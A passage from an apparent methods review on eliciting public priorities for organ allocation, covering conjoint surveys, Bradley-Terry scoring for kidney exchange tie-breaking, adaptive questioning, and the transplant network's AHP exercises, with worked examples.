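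The latent class model, which sorted respondents into three groups, makes that result less convincing. About 27% cared most about survival. Another 41% cared about both survival and age, and slightly favored frontline health workers. Both groups gave some priority to carers. The remaining 32% followed no clear pattern and leaned slightly toward patients with a 5% chance of survival, perhaps because some had misread the scale. One choice was between a 55-year-old who had a young child and a 50% chance of survival, and a 75-year-old with a 25% chance. In the first two groups, 27 of 28 respondents chose the 55-year-old, compared with 5 of 15 in the third.

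If some people read the survival figures backwards, the basic model understates the weight of survival relative to everything else. The third group's answers are worth keeping because its members took about as long over the survey as the others, and after 57% of their choices they said a coin toss would have been fairer. Some may have answered at random because they objected to choosing. An allocation rule that ignored them would leave out a real view, although the survey can't show how many people hold it.

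In the newest organ survey, *Do patients think it's worth waiting for a kidney?*, Wu, Reed and colleagues (2026) asked patients on American waiting lists about accepting lower-quality kidneys for themselves, and examined how their preferences changed with time on the list. Such answers could help a matching system predict which offers patients will refuse, but they don't show who those patients think should get a kidney first.

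### Average effects and what the majority wants

Many conjoint studies, especially in political science, report average marginal component effects (AMCEs) instead of logit coefficients. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis*, introduced the measure. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes from a reference level ℓ₀ to another level ℓ:

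AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = average over a of [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)]

Here a is a combination of the patient's other attributes, and Ȳ is the probability that a randomly chosen respondent picks that patient over a randomly generated rival. If all attributes are assigned at random, the analyst can estimate the AMCE with little more than subtraction. When respondents choose 56% of the patients described as children and 44% of those described as adults, the AMCE of being a child is 12 percentage points. The analyst doesn't have to assume that people add up attributes in a weighted sum.

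This simplicity is a drawback for anyone who wants a scoring rule, because the AMCE depends on the other attributes in the survey and how much they vary. If the patients differ greatly in their chances of survival, respondents will choose mostly on survival and the AMCE of being a child will shrink, even if they care about children as much as before. The 2026 hiring study also warns that differences between such effects are not exchange rates. An effect of 12 points for children and 6 for long waits does not mean that being a child is worth two long waits.

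Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that political scientists often take a positive AMCE to mean that most people prefer the attribute. The AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents slightly favor patients who live near the hospital, and living nearby raises their probability of choosing a patient by 5 percentage points. The other 40 feel strongly that remote patients already get worse care, and for them living nearby lowers the probability by 20 points. The AMCE is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points, although a majority prefers the nearby patient.

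Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but say the measure was never meant to show what a majority prefers. In an election, it measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's average share of the vote, and they argue that the strength of voters' preferences should count because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but almost nobody would vote on that basis, so the effect on votes is close to zero. The defenders add that typical conjoint surveys collect too few answers per person to show what fraction of people prefer an attribute. Abramson and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a method for bounding that fraction.

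The AMCE's defenders are right that strength of preference matters for allocation rules, since a weight should express how much an attribute counts and in which direction. But an average lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with mild ones, and whether it should is a moral question that choosing a statistic can't settle. A claim that people "support" or "oppose" an attribute needs evidence of how many individuals fall on each side, as well as the AMCE.

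*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a small AMCE does not show that an attribute is irrelevant, because opposed preferences can cancel. The same can happen with logit coefficients for a whole sample. In the Australian survey, the basic model showed no significant preference for frontline health workers, even though the largest of the three groups favored them.

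### How these surveys go wrong

Respondents infer details that a description leaves out. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives the example of a survey that mentions a candidate's race but not the party. If respondents guess the party from the race, the measured effect of race is partly an effect of party. In allocation surveys, respondents can similarly use a patient's age to guess how many years the patient would gain. The UK questions gave age but not life expectancy, so some of the priority for younger patients may have been priority for longer benefit. The German physicians knew the life years gained and still gave younger patients a large advantage, which suggests that age itself mattered, at least to them.

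Designers can detect this problem by showing the missing attribute to a random half of the sample and checking whether a coefficient changes between the halves. They have to do this while the survey is running, because they generally can't work out afterwards what people would have chosen with the extra information. If the final rule includes both age and life years, weights from a survey that mentioned only age will count the same benefit twice.

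Some respondents look at a single attribute and ignore the rest. For example, a respondent may pick the patient with the better prognosis every time the two differ. Someone choosing at random would do this across ten such pairs about once in a thousand times. Street and colleagues showed everyone some pairs in which one or more attributes were tied, so nobody could answer every question this way. A respondent who follows this pattern may sincerely believe that survival should always come first, as it would in a tiered system, rather than being lazy. In that case, no exchange rate between attributes describes the person's view, and the average weight will imply a willingness to trade that the person does not have.

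Surveys can also describe implausible patients. One pair in the UK pilot compared a 70-year-old with severe arthritis and 12 years to live with a 45-year-old who had no other illness but fewer years to live. People who don't believe a description may substitute their own guess, and their answers are then poor evidence of how they value the stated levels. The usual signs are complaints in pilot interviews and coefficients that change when the analyst drops the implausible pairs. Clark and colleagues replaced life expectancy with a list of illnesses to avoid such cases.

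Designers can also ban unlikely combinations, but the bans make the attributes harder to separate. In the Australian survey, all patients aged 75 or 85 had to be retired. The standard errors for those two ages were about 0.2, roughly twice the figure for age 65, because the model could hardly separate the effect of old age from that of retirement. The survey still included some unlikely patients, such as a 75-year-old with a teenage child.

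People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Asking them to choose between two patients reduces this pressure somewhat, since a respondent who passes over an unemployed patient can point to another difference. When people reject an attribute if asked directly but it still affects their choices, that suggests this bias. Employment showed no such gap in the UK pilot, where most respondents said it should not count and it had no significant effect on whom they chose. In the Israeli survey, donor registration counted for more in people's choices than in their stated criteria. Respondents may have been hiding a preference, or they may not have known they had one until they faced a concrete case. Designers could test the first explanation by randomly assigning half the sample to a private online form and half to an interviewer.

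## Comparing whole patients two at a time

A conjoint survey estimates how much each attribute adds to a patient's claim. Researchers can use the same kind of question, "which of these two patients should get the kidney?", to give each patient as a whole a single score, without assuming anything about how the attributes combine. With enough answers from one respondent, they can also fit a model to that person alone. A computer can reduce the number of questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far.

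### Scores from wins and losses

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient has a positive score p, and the probability that a respondent picks A over B is

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If A's score is three times B's, respondents should pick A 75% of the time. Only the ratios between scores matter, so multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the predictions. This is the logit model with each score written as p = e^V, except that each patient has a separate score instead of a total built up from attributes.

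Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients and 100 judgments of each pair. A beats B 63 times, A beats C 72 times, and B beats C 58 times. A therefore has 135 wins, B has 37 + 58 = 95, and C has 28 + 42 = 70. The best-fitting scores are those for which every patient's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. To find them by hand, start with a score of 1 for everyone and repeatedly apply this update:

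new p_A = (A's wins) / [100/(p_A + p_B) + 100/(p_A + p_C)]

The updates for B and C have the same form. In the first round every denominator is 100, so the new scores are 1.35, 0.95 and 0.70. Dividing them all by 1.35 keeps A at 1, and the next round starts from these rescaled scores.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
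| Final | 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

With the final scores, the model predicts 64 wins for A over B, 71 for A over C and 59 for B over C. Each prediction is off by about one win because the model has only two free ratios to fit three results.

The fit can be much worse if preferences run in a circle. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents prefer patient A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each patient then has 100 wins, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. An analyst who looked only at the scores would think respondents were indifferent.

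### Eight kidney patients

For their second survey, Freedman and colleagues described patients by age, drinking and other health problems, the three traits they had kept. Each trait had two levels, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers recruited 289 new participants on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 each to judge all 28 pairs in random order, which took seven minutes on average. Half of the participants saw each pair with the two patients' positions on the screen swapped. The table gives the share of comparisons that each patient won and the Bradley-Terry score fitted to the 8,092 choices.

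| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No major problems | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
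| 70 | 5 a day | No major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age counted most, but drinking and health together could outweigh it. By these scores, about 60% of participants would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. If the younger patient had also had skin cancer, 66% would choose the older one.

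The scores also allow a rough check of how well a weighted sum would work. On average, being 30 instead of 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 11, drinking lightly instead of heavily by 8, and having no cancer by 3.5. Taking logarithms turns these factors into points that add up. Over the ranges in the survey, age then has about 43% of the weight, drinking 36% and cancer 22%. A weighted sum is a fair approximation but not an exact fit, because it requires each factor to be the same for every patient, and cancer divides the score by 4.2 for a young light drinker but by 2.9 for a young heavy drinker.

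A Bradley-Terry score measures how predictable participants' choices are, which is related to the strength of their preferences but isn't the same thing. The second score, 0.236, is lower than the first because participants rarely preferred the second patient to the first. They might have chosen this way even if they all thought the difference between the patients was small. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the score as meaning that the second patient's life is worth a quarter as much as the first patient's.

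Participants also had to guess what "skin cancer in remission" meant for a patient's prospects. Freedman and colleagues think people whose answers will affect a real exchange should be able to get expert advice on questions like this. They also think attributes such as age need more than two levels.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange looks for cycles, in which each patient's donor gives a kidney to the next patient and the last donor gives to the first. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This keeps cycles short, usually to two, three or four patient-donor pairs.

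Often several sets of cycles produce the same number of transplants. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two transplants are possible and one patient with type B goes without. A standard algorithm picks arbitrarily between the two type B patients.

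Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties like this one. Their algorithm first finds Q, the largest number of transplants possible. It then finds the set of cycles with the highest total score in which no pair appears in more than one cycle and at least Q patients get a kidney. Participants had never compared one patient with two, so the researchers had no evidence about how many lower-scoring patients should outweigh one higher-scoring patient.

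They tested the method on a simulated exchange modeled on the American one, with 20 runs of five years each. Pairs joined and left every day, and half of the planned transplants fell through, as many do in practice. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The new algorithm matched the three highest-scoring types substantially more often than the standard one did, and the three lowest-scoring types substantially less often.

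Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. The other pairs nearly always had several possible partners, and both algorithms matched them at similarly high rates. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O could therefore lose a transplant because of the moral weights, while one with type AB would hardly be affected. The participants never saw the patients' blood types, so they could not consider this.

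### When the order of the scores is enough

Because the Bradley-Terry scores don't measure how much more one life matters than another, Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores. The top type of patient kept a score of 1, the next had 0.999, and so on down to 0.993. The exchange matched each type at almost the same rate as before, and other scores that kept the same order made similarly little difference.

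The likely reason is that most ties are choices between two patients. If two sets of transplants are the same except for one person, the set with the higher-scoring person wins, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9. Its size can matter only when the sets differ by at least two people. Suppose one set includes the top and bottom patients from the table, and the other has the second and third in their place. The first set wins by 1.003 to 0.339 with the original scores, but loses by 1.993 to 1.997 with the evenly spaced ones. Such cases must have been too rare in the simulation to change the overall rates.

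The result would not hold for an exchange that dropped the first step and just maximized the total score. With the original scores, a two-way swap between the top and bottom patients scores 1.003, while a three-way swap among the second, third and fourth scores 0.41. The exchange would choose the two-way swap and arrange one fewer transplant. With evenly spaced scores, the three-way swap would score much higher than the two-way swap.

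It would also fail for a composite score. If an exchange gave 0.1 of a point for each year of waiting, the second patient in the table would need to wait 7.6 years longer than the first to catch up under the original scores, but only four days longer under the evenly spaced ones. Combining profile scores with other attributes therefore requires evidence about the size of the gaps, which Bradley-Terry scores alone don't provide.

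### Fitting a model to one person

Scoring whole patients is practical only for a small set of profiles. Ten profiles make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. A patient outside the set, such as a 50-year-old who has two drinks a day, also has no score. For longer lists of attributes, researchers go back to attribute weights but can estimate them separately for each respondent. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this by fitting a logit model to each person's answers. They described kidney patients by eight attributes, including child dependents, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. The 404 people in their analysis each judged 60 pairs per session, over at least three sessions.

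The researchers then trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. These personal models made fewer errors than a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on all the participants' pooled answers. This suggests that people's moral weights differ enough that an average would describe many of them badly. But the two approaches also used different types of model, so it's unclear how much of the difference in errors came from pooling.

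Asking people so many questions is expensive, so a designer might consider asking a language model instead. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange study to several models from 2024 and 2025. The models agreed with the 289 participants about the top two and bottom two patients, but many models gave drinking more weight than age. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Newer models may match people's answers more closely, but a designer would need human answers to check.

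In a related set of kidney questions answered by 132 people, training the open model Qwen-3-14B on human choices raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same answers reached 78%, so the language model added no accuracy beyond what a much simpler model could learn from those answers.

### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, gets more information from each answer. Suppose a rule scores patients only on expected survival and waiting time, each from 0 to 1, with weights w and 1 − w. A respondent compares patient A, who scores 0.5 higher on survival, with patient B, who scores 0.5 higher on waiting time. If the respondent picks A, w must be above 0.5, which rules out the lower half of its range.

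The best next question halves the remaining range of w. Suppose w is known to lie between 0.5 and 1, and patient A is ahead by 0.2 on survival while B is ahead by 0.6 on waiting. The respondent should pick A only if 0.2w is greater than 0.6(1 − w), which means w is above 0.75. Picking B therefore leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.75. Because each answer halves the range, seven questions narrow w to within one percentage point. A random question is more likely to be wasted. If the value of w at which its two patients tie is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it has a 75% chance of falling outside the remaining range, where earlier answers already determine the response.

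With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line. With more attributes, the shape has more dimensions, and a computer looks for a pair of patients whose cut passes close to the middle. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with six weights in which a method of this kind needed up to about 50 questions, while random questions had not reached the target accuracy after 250. The study's human participants compared the results of whole policies instead of patients and needed about 40 questions each.

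Simple halving can't recover from a mistake. If a respondent's true weight on survival is 0.55 and they pick the wrong patient in the first question, the computer discards all weights above 0.5, and no later answer can restore them. Practical methods keep any weights that fit the answers, allowing for a limited amount of respondent error.

### Tests with people and with simulated respondents

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested a method with this kind of slack during the Covid pandemic, in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They too asked about policies, using 25 simulated ways of allocating critical care beds in the UK, described by results such as life-years saved and survival in each age group. Each of the 193 participants answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear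 their memory. The computer used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and participants then chose which of the two recommendations they preferred.

Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 (about 61%) chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues call this a 21% advantage, meaning that the difference of 33 people is 21% of the 155. The improvement is real but moderate, with a margin of error of around eight percentage points on the 61% figure. About a fifth of participants got the same policy from both methods or were indifferent between the two.

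The experiment tested whether the method finds a policy that people like, which is easier than measuring their weights. The computer selected questions that would improve its recommendation, so the questions didn't need to cover a weight that wouldn't change which of the 25 policies ranked first. A designer who wants weights for a scoring rule needs a method that narrows down the weights themselves.

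In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions in which adaptive questions stop helping. They compared two adaptive methods with random questions over up to 50 comparisons, using simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. The better adaptive method, a Bayesian one, assigns probabilities to the possible weights and picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

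Both adaptive methods beat random questions as long as respondents kept the same weights. The researchers then had respondents change their weights partway through, for example by dropping every attribute except the one they cared about most. With five attributes and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was beating random questions again within another ten. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions had been chosen to refine weights the respondent no longer held.

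The kind of inconsistency also mattered. If respondents had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged a close case, the Bayesian method still performed best, in one setting after as few as 20 comparisons. If their weights shifted a little with every question, adaptive questions had almost no advantage. Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when simulated respondents followed if-then rules instead of adding up attributes, such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. For these respondents, adaptive questions did no better than random ones when there were few attributes, and were only slightly ahead after 30 comparisons when there were many.

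These simulations don't contradict the Covid experiment, in which real people answered only ten adaptive questions and had little time to change their minds. They do suggest keeping sessions short. Keswani and colleagues also propose ignoring the first few answers, when respondents may still be working out what they think, or giving more weight to recent ones. Moral questions pose a further difficulty because, as the computer narrows its estimate of a person's weights, it presents pairs that are nearly tied, and people answer these hard cases less consistently.

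### Choosing between these methods and a conjoint survey

Scoring whole patients works best when a rule will sort people into a few types and the designers don't want to assume that the effects of different attributes can simply be added together. It suits tie-breaking because the order in which it ranks the types is the most reliable part of the result. For a composite score with many attributes, a conjoint survey is more useful because its weights also apply to patients whom nobody has judged.

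The choice between adaptive questions and a conjoint survey depends mainly on whether the designers need to know each person's weights. A 12-member allocation committee might want to see where its members disagree, but it is too small for an ordinary survey to be very informative. Answering 30 or 40 adaptive questions could give each member a set of weights to examine and correct. A conjoint survey can use far fewer questions per person. The UK kidney survey used nine pairs per person, which was enough to estimate group averages but not anyone's own weights.

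Some methods make each comparison easier by describing only some of a patient's attributes. *PAPRIKA*, for example, describes two hypothetical people by just two attributes at a time. Hospitals and researchers have used it to set priorities for elective surgery and Covid admissions. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis to Prioritize People for COVID-19 Vaccination*, a Tunisian team invited 100 experts and frontline doctors to answer questions of this kind about who should be vaccinated first. However, respondents can't show that an attribute matters more in combination with a third one.

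Adaptive surveys are harder to audit because people see different questions. In the Covid experiment, 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. Johnston and colleagues had prepared a table showing which question would follow each of the 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers. Publishing such a table would let an auditor check that the computer had followed it. Asking everyone the same few extra pairs at the end would also let the auditor compare respondents directly and test whether each person's fitted weights predict answers that weren't used to fit them.

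## Rating criteria against one another

Designers can also ask people to compare the attributes themselves. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the attributes are called criteria. Participants compare two criteria at a time, choosing the more important one and rating how much more important it is on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The US transplant network used AHP for its 2020 lung exercise and again in 2022 for kidneys.

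### From ratings to weights

Suppose a committee member rates urgency as twice as important as survival and six times as important as efficiency, and survival as four times as important as efficiency. Each number in the table shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. The lower half contains the reciprocals, so survival is half as important as urgency.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
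|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The simplest way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row. For urgency this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6, or 2.29. The three means add up to 3.90, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

Saaty's own method uses weights w that satisfy Cw = λw, where C is the table of ratings and λ is the largest number for which such weights exist (the largest eigenvalue of C). With three criteria the two methods always give the same weights, but with four or more they can differ.

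The member's ratings are slightly inconsistent. They make urgency twice as important as survival and survival four times as important as efficiency, which implies that urgency is eight times as important as efficiency, but the member rated it six times as important. With n criteria, λ equals n when the ratings are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). Here λ is 3.009, so the index is 0.0046. Dividing it by the average index for random ratings, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of roughly 0.01. Saaty proposed 0.10 as the highest acceptable ratio.

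Now suppose the member moves one slider the wrong way, making efficiency six times as important as urgency.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 0.22 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Efficiency | 6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.37 |

The member now rates urgency above survival, survival above efficiency, and efficiency above urgency. The consistency ratio rises to about 1.6, which is worse than random answers typically produce. The weights also contradict one of the member's ratings, because survival gets nearly twice the weight of urgency even though the member rated urgency higher. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, call this a rank reversal. The ratio shows that the ratings are inconsistent but not which one to correct, so the member has to review all three.

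A high ratio can also come from the scale itself. Someone who thinks urgency is five times as important as survival, and survival five times as important as efficiency, would need to enter 25 for urgency over efficiency, but the scale stops at 9. Entering 9 produces a ratio of about 0.10 and lowers the weight on urgency from 81% to 74%. A low ratio doesn't show that a participant understood the criteria.

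Another difficulty is that people tend to think in words rather than numbers. The network's online tool labelled ratings of 2 and 3 "moderate" and ratings of 4 and 5 "strong". With only two criteria, a "moderate" 3 already splits the weight 75% to 25%, and a participant who picks "strong" may not mean that one criterion is five times as important as the other.

The numbers assigned to verbal judgments can even change the order of the weights. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) used a NASA example in which astronauts had marked which features of a space habitat were more important without saying by how much. Saaty's method ranked trash removal slightly above a table when each preference counted as 2, but below it when each counted as 6. They proved that this kind of reversal can't happen when the weights are calculated with geometric means, although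 the sizes of the weights still depend on the numbers chosen.

### The lung exercise of 2020

The network opened its lung exercise to anyone who registered online between August and the start of October 2020, and promoted it at regional and committee meetings. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) describes the results. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) does the same for the kidney exercise.

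| Group | Lungs, 196 people | Kidneys, 431 people |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% | 65% |
| Patients, donors and their families | 31% | 10% |
| Organ procurement staff | 9% | 8% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 7% | 11% |
| General public and others | 5% | 1% |
| Tissue-typing laboratory staff | 4% | 6% |

The lung participants compared six criteria in 15 pairs and answered one more question about two kinds of placement efficiency. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per question. A committee member reported that some patients found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

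When the six groups counted equally, being under 18 received 22% of the weight, post-transplant survival 19%, urgency and candidate biology 18% each, past organ donation 11% and placement efficiency 10%. Counting the groups equally stopped hospital professionals from dominating the result, but it gave about ten members of the public as much influence as 86 professionals.

The groups disagreed most about past donors. Organ procurement staff ranked them first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Network staff thought the procurement workers might have drawn on their experience with kidneys, for which past donors already had priority. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first.

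Alcorn also compared how each group divided weight between waitlist urgency and post-transplant survival, the two parts of the lung score used at the time. The committee's weights come from minutes published by OPTN (2020).

| | Waitlist urgency | Post-transplant survival |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 36% | 64% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 56% | 44% |
| Lung score then in force | 67% | 33% |
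| Lung committee | about 75% | about 25% |

Every group in the exercise wanted to give survival more weight than the existing score did. The public's figures nearly reverse that score, but they come from about ten people who chose to take part. The patients were not representative either, and many lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. Network staff replied that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that informed participants mattered more than numbers. That reasonably justifies using the exercise for advice, but not treating the 36 to 64 split as the view of the American public.

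The averages also don't show the disagreement within groups. Among both patients and hospital professionals, some gave extreme ratings in favor of urgency and others gave them in favor of survival.

Participants may not all have been answering the same question. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, but many people's comments were about longer survival. According to the minutes of a later meeting (OPTN, 2020), committee members said they had answered with one year in mind and would have answered differently about the long term. Most recipients live for a year, so it is understandable that the committee gave one-year survival little weight. Part of its disagreement with the public could therefore be about what "survival" meant.

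At the same meeting, network staff converted the weights into exchange rates. Under the committee's weights, one fewer expected day of life on the waiting list was worth 2.8 extra days after a transplant, compared with 0.9 days under the combined weights from the public exercise and two under the score in force. Over long distances, that one-day difference was worth 47 nautical miles under the committee's weights and 27 under those from the exercise. One member found the distance figures unsettling and said their answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers.

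A conjoint survey would have included them. The staff had considered one but chose AHP because they thought conjoint surveys worked less well with patients. That reason is not very convincing, since hundreds of kidney patients answered the UK conjoint survey. The network got another chance to change the wording when it turned to kidney allocation.

### Describing criteria as patients

When staff followed up unusual answers from the lung exercise, they found that some participants had confused importance with frequency. They gave past donors a low rating because past donors rarely need a lung, although the question was how much priority a past donor who does need one should get. A few had also mixed up the needs of different organs.

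For the kidney exercise, the network described each criterion as a type of patient. Participants compared a child who had never donated an organ with an adult who had, assuming the two were otherwise the same. Previously, they had compared the goal of improving children's access with the goal of rewarding past donors. Minutes from OPTN (2022) describe the new comparison as more direct and easier to understand. In its new instructions, the network also told participants to ignore how often each case occurs.

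The 431 participants compared eight types of patient, or 28 pairs. Taking the overall preference in each pair produces a single order with no circles:

1. A patient who is losing all access to dialysis.
2. A patient who is extremely hard to match.
3. A child and a past donor, roughly level.
4. A patient expected to live a long time with an especially long-lasting kidney.
5. A patient who has waited 10 to 15 years.
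6. A patient whose kidneys have failed after a liver transplant.
7. A patient a short drive from the donor hospital.

An orderly overall result doesn't show that each participant was consistent, because individual contradictions can cancel out. The groups' weights were fairly similar, although patients and the public gave more weight to past donors and less to urgency than other groups did. The public, which was only about four people (1% of 431 participants), also gave more weight to waiting time.

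The kidney committee's vice chair wondered whether some people had misunderstood "medical urgency", according to minutes from OPTN (2022). Another member thought patients might want priority for past donors because they worried about their own donors needing a kidney one day. A member of the network's patient committee suggested that the public had favored easily understood criteria, such as childhood and waiting time (OPTN, 2022). If so, some of the public's weights reflect how clear the wording was as well as what people value. The patient committee asked to repeat the exercise because its members expected their rankings to change after the discussion.

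The new wording probably reduced the confusion about frequency, but nobody can measure its effect by comparing the two exercises, because the organ, the criteria and the mix of participants also changed. Randomly giving half of the kidney participants the old wording would have tested the effect directly.

Describing patients also created new ambiguities. One participant objected to the choice between a child and a patient with a long expected survival, because a child would normally have both traits. Four days after the exercise opened, the network had to clarify that the alternative to a "very nearby" patient was one who could be reached only by a very long flight. Earlier respondents might have pictured a patient two hours away by road.

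### Why importance needs a range

The ambiguity about distance is an example of the main objection to AHP. The question "how important is survival?" has no definite answer until participants know how much survival varies. Living ten years instead of one matters far more than living 1,010 days instead of 1,000. Participants who don't see a range have to imagine one, and the designers later apply the resulting weight to whatever range the rating scale uses.

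With the weights of 0.59 for urgency and 0.32 for survival from the earlier example, the range of the survival scale can decide who gets an organ. Two patients, Ivy and Sam, are equally far from the donor. Ivy's urgency rating is 0.1 higher, which gives her a lead of 5.9 points out of 100, but Sam expects to live 200 days longer after a transplant. If the survival scale runs from 0 to 1,826 days, those 200 days are worth 3.5 points, and Ivy gets the organ. If it runs from 900 to 1,500 days, they are worth 10.7 points, and Sam gets it, even though nobody's answers have changed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the same point about weighted averages in general, that the ranking depends on the scoring scales even when the weights are held constant.

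The problem affected the lung score too, because participants weighed survival over one year and the final score measures it over five. A weight of 25% spread over 1,826 days gives each day a fifth of the value it would have over 365 days. A participant who wanted a day of life to count the same before and after a transplant would need to give survival more weight under the five-year measure.

The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people judge the importance of moving from the worst value of a criterion to the best. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance from the UK government, treats this as the critical step in making trade-offs. A designer could carry it out as follows:

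1. Describe a patient with the lowest-priority value on every criterion. This patient is likely to survive the next year without a transplant, would live 900 days of the following five years with one, and is a long flight from the donor.
2. State the highest-priority values, such as a few days to live without a transplant, 1,600 days of life with one, and a short drive to the donor.
3. Ask which single change should raise the patient's priority most, and give it 100 points.
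4. Ask participants to rate the other changes against it.

If the change in urgency gets 100 points, survival 60 and distance 15, dividing each by the total of 175 gives weights of 57%, 34% and 9%. If the survival range is then halved to the 350 days from 1,250 to 1,600, a participant who values every day equally should give survival 30 points instead of 60. Its weight falls to 21%, but each day of survival is still worth the same relative to urgency. A participant who keeps survival at 60 points doubles the value of each day and might not notice.

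The kidney exercise came close to this method. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) reports that participants compared the extremes of two criteria. But the extremes didn't always match the rating scales. The profile described a wait of 10 to 15 years, while the committee's scale awarded the full weight at 10 years and extra points after that. If a participant pictured a 15-year wait, the rule would give each year of waiting 50% more points than that participant intended.

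Swing weighting takes longer to explain, and participants have to imagine several medical ranges at once. It ties the weights to changes that a scoring rule can use, though it can't make people's values more stable. The network used its AHP results to guide which weights to simulate, so it had a later chance to correct mistakes about range, which a designer loses by putting such weights straight into a rule.

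### When adding an option changes the order

Critics have long objected that adding a third option can reverse AHP's ranking of the other two. This can happen when people use AHP to rate the options themselves and then divide each rating by the total for all options.

Suppose urgency and survival have equal weights. Ivy is three times as urgent as Sam, and Sam's survival prospects are four times as good as Ivy's. Ivy's shares are 75% for urgency and 20% for survival, an average of 47.5%, so Sam leads with 52.5%. If Max, who is identical to Sam, joins the list, Ivy's shares fall to 60% and 11%, an average of 36%. Sam now splits his large survival share with Max, and his average drops to 32%. Ivy moves ahead even though nothing about her or Sam has changed.

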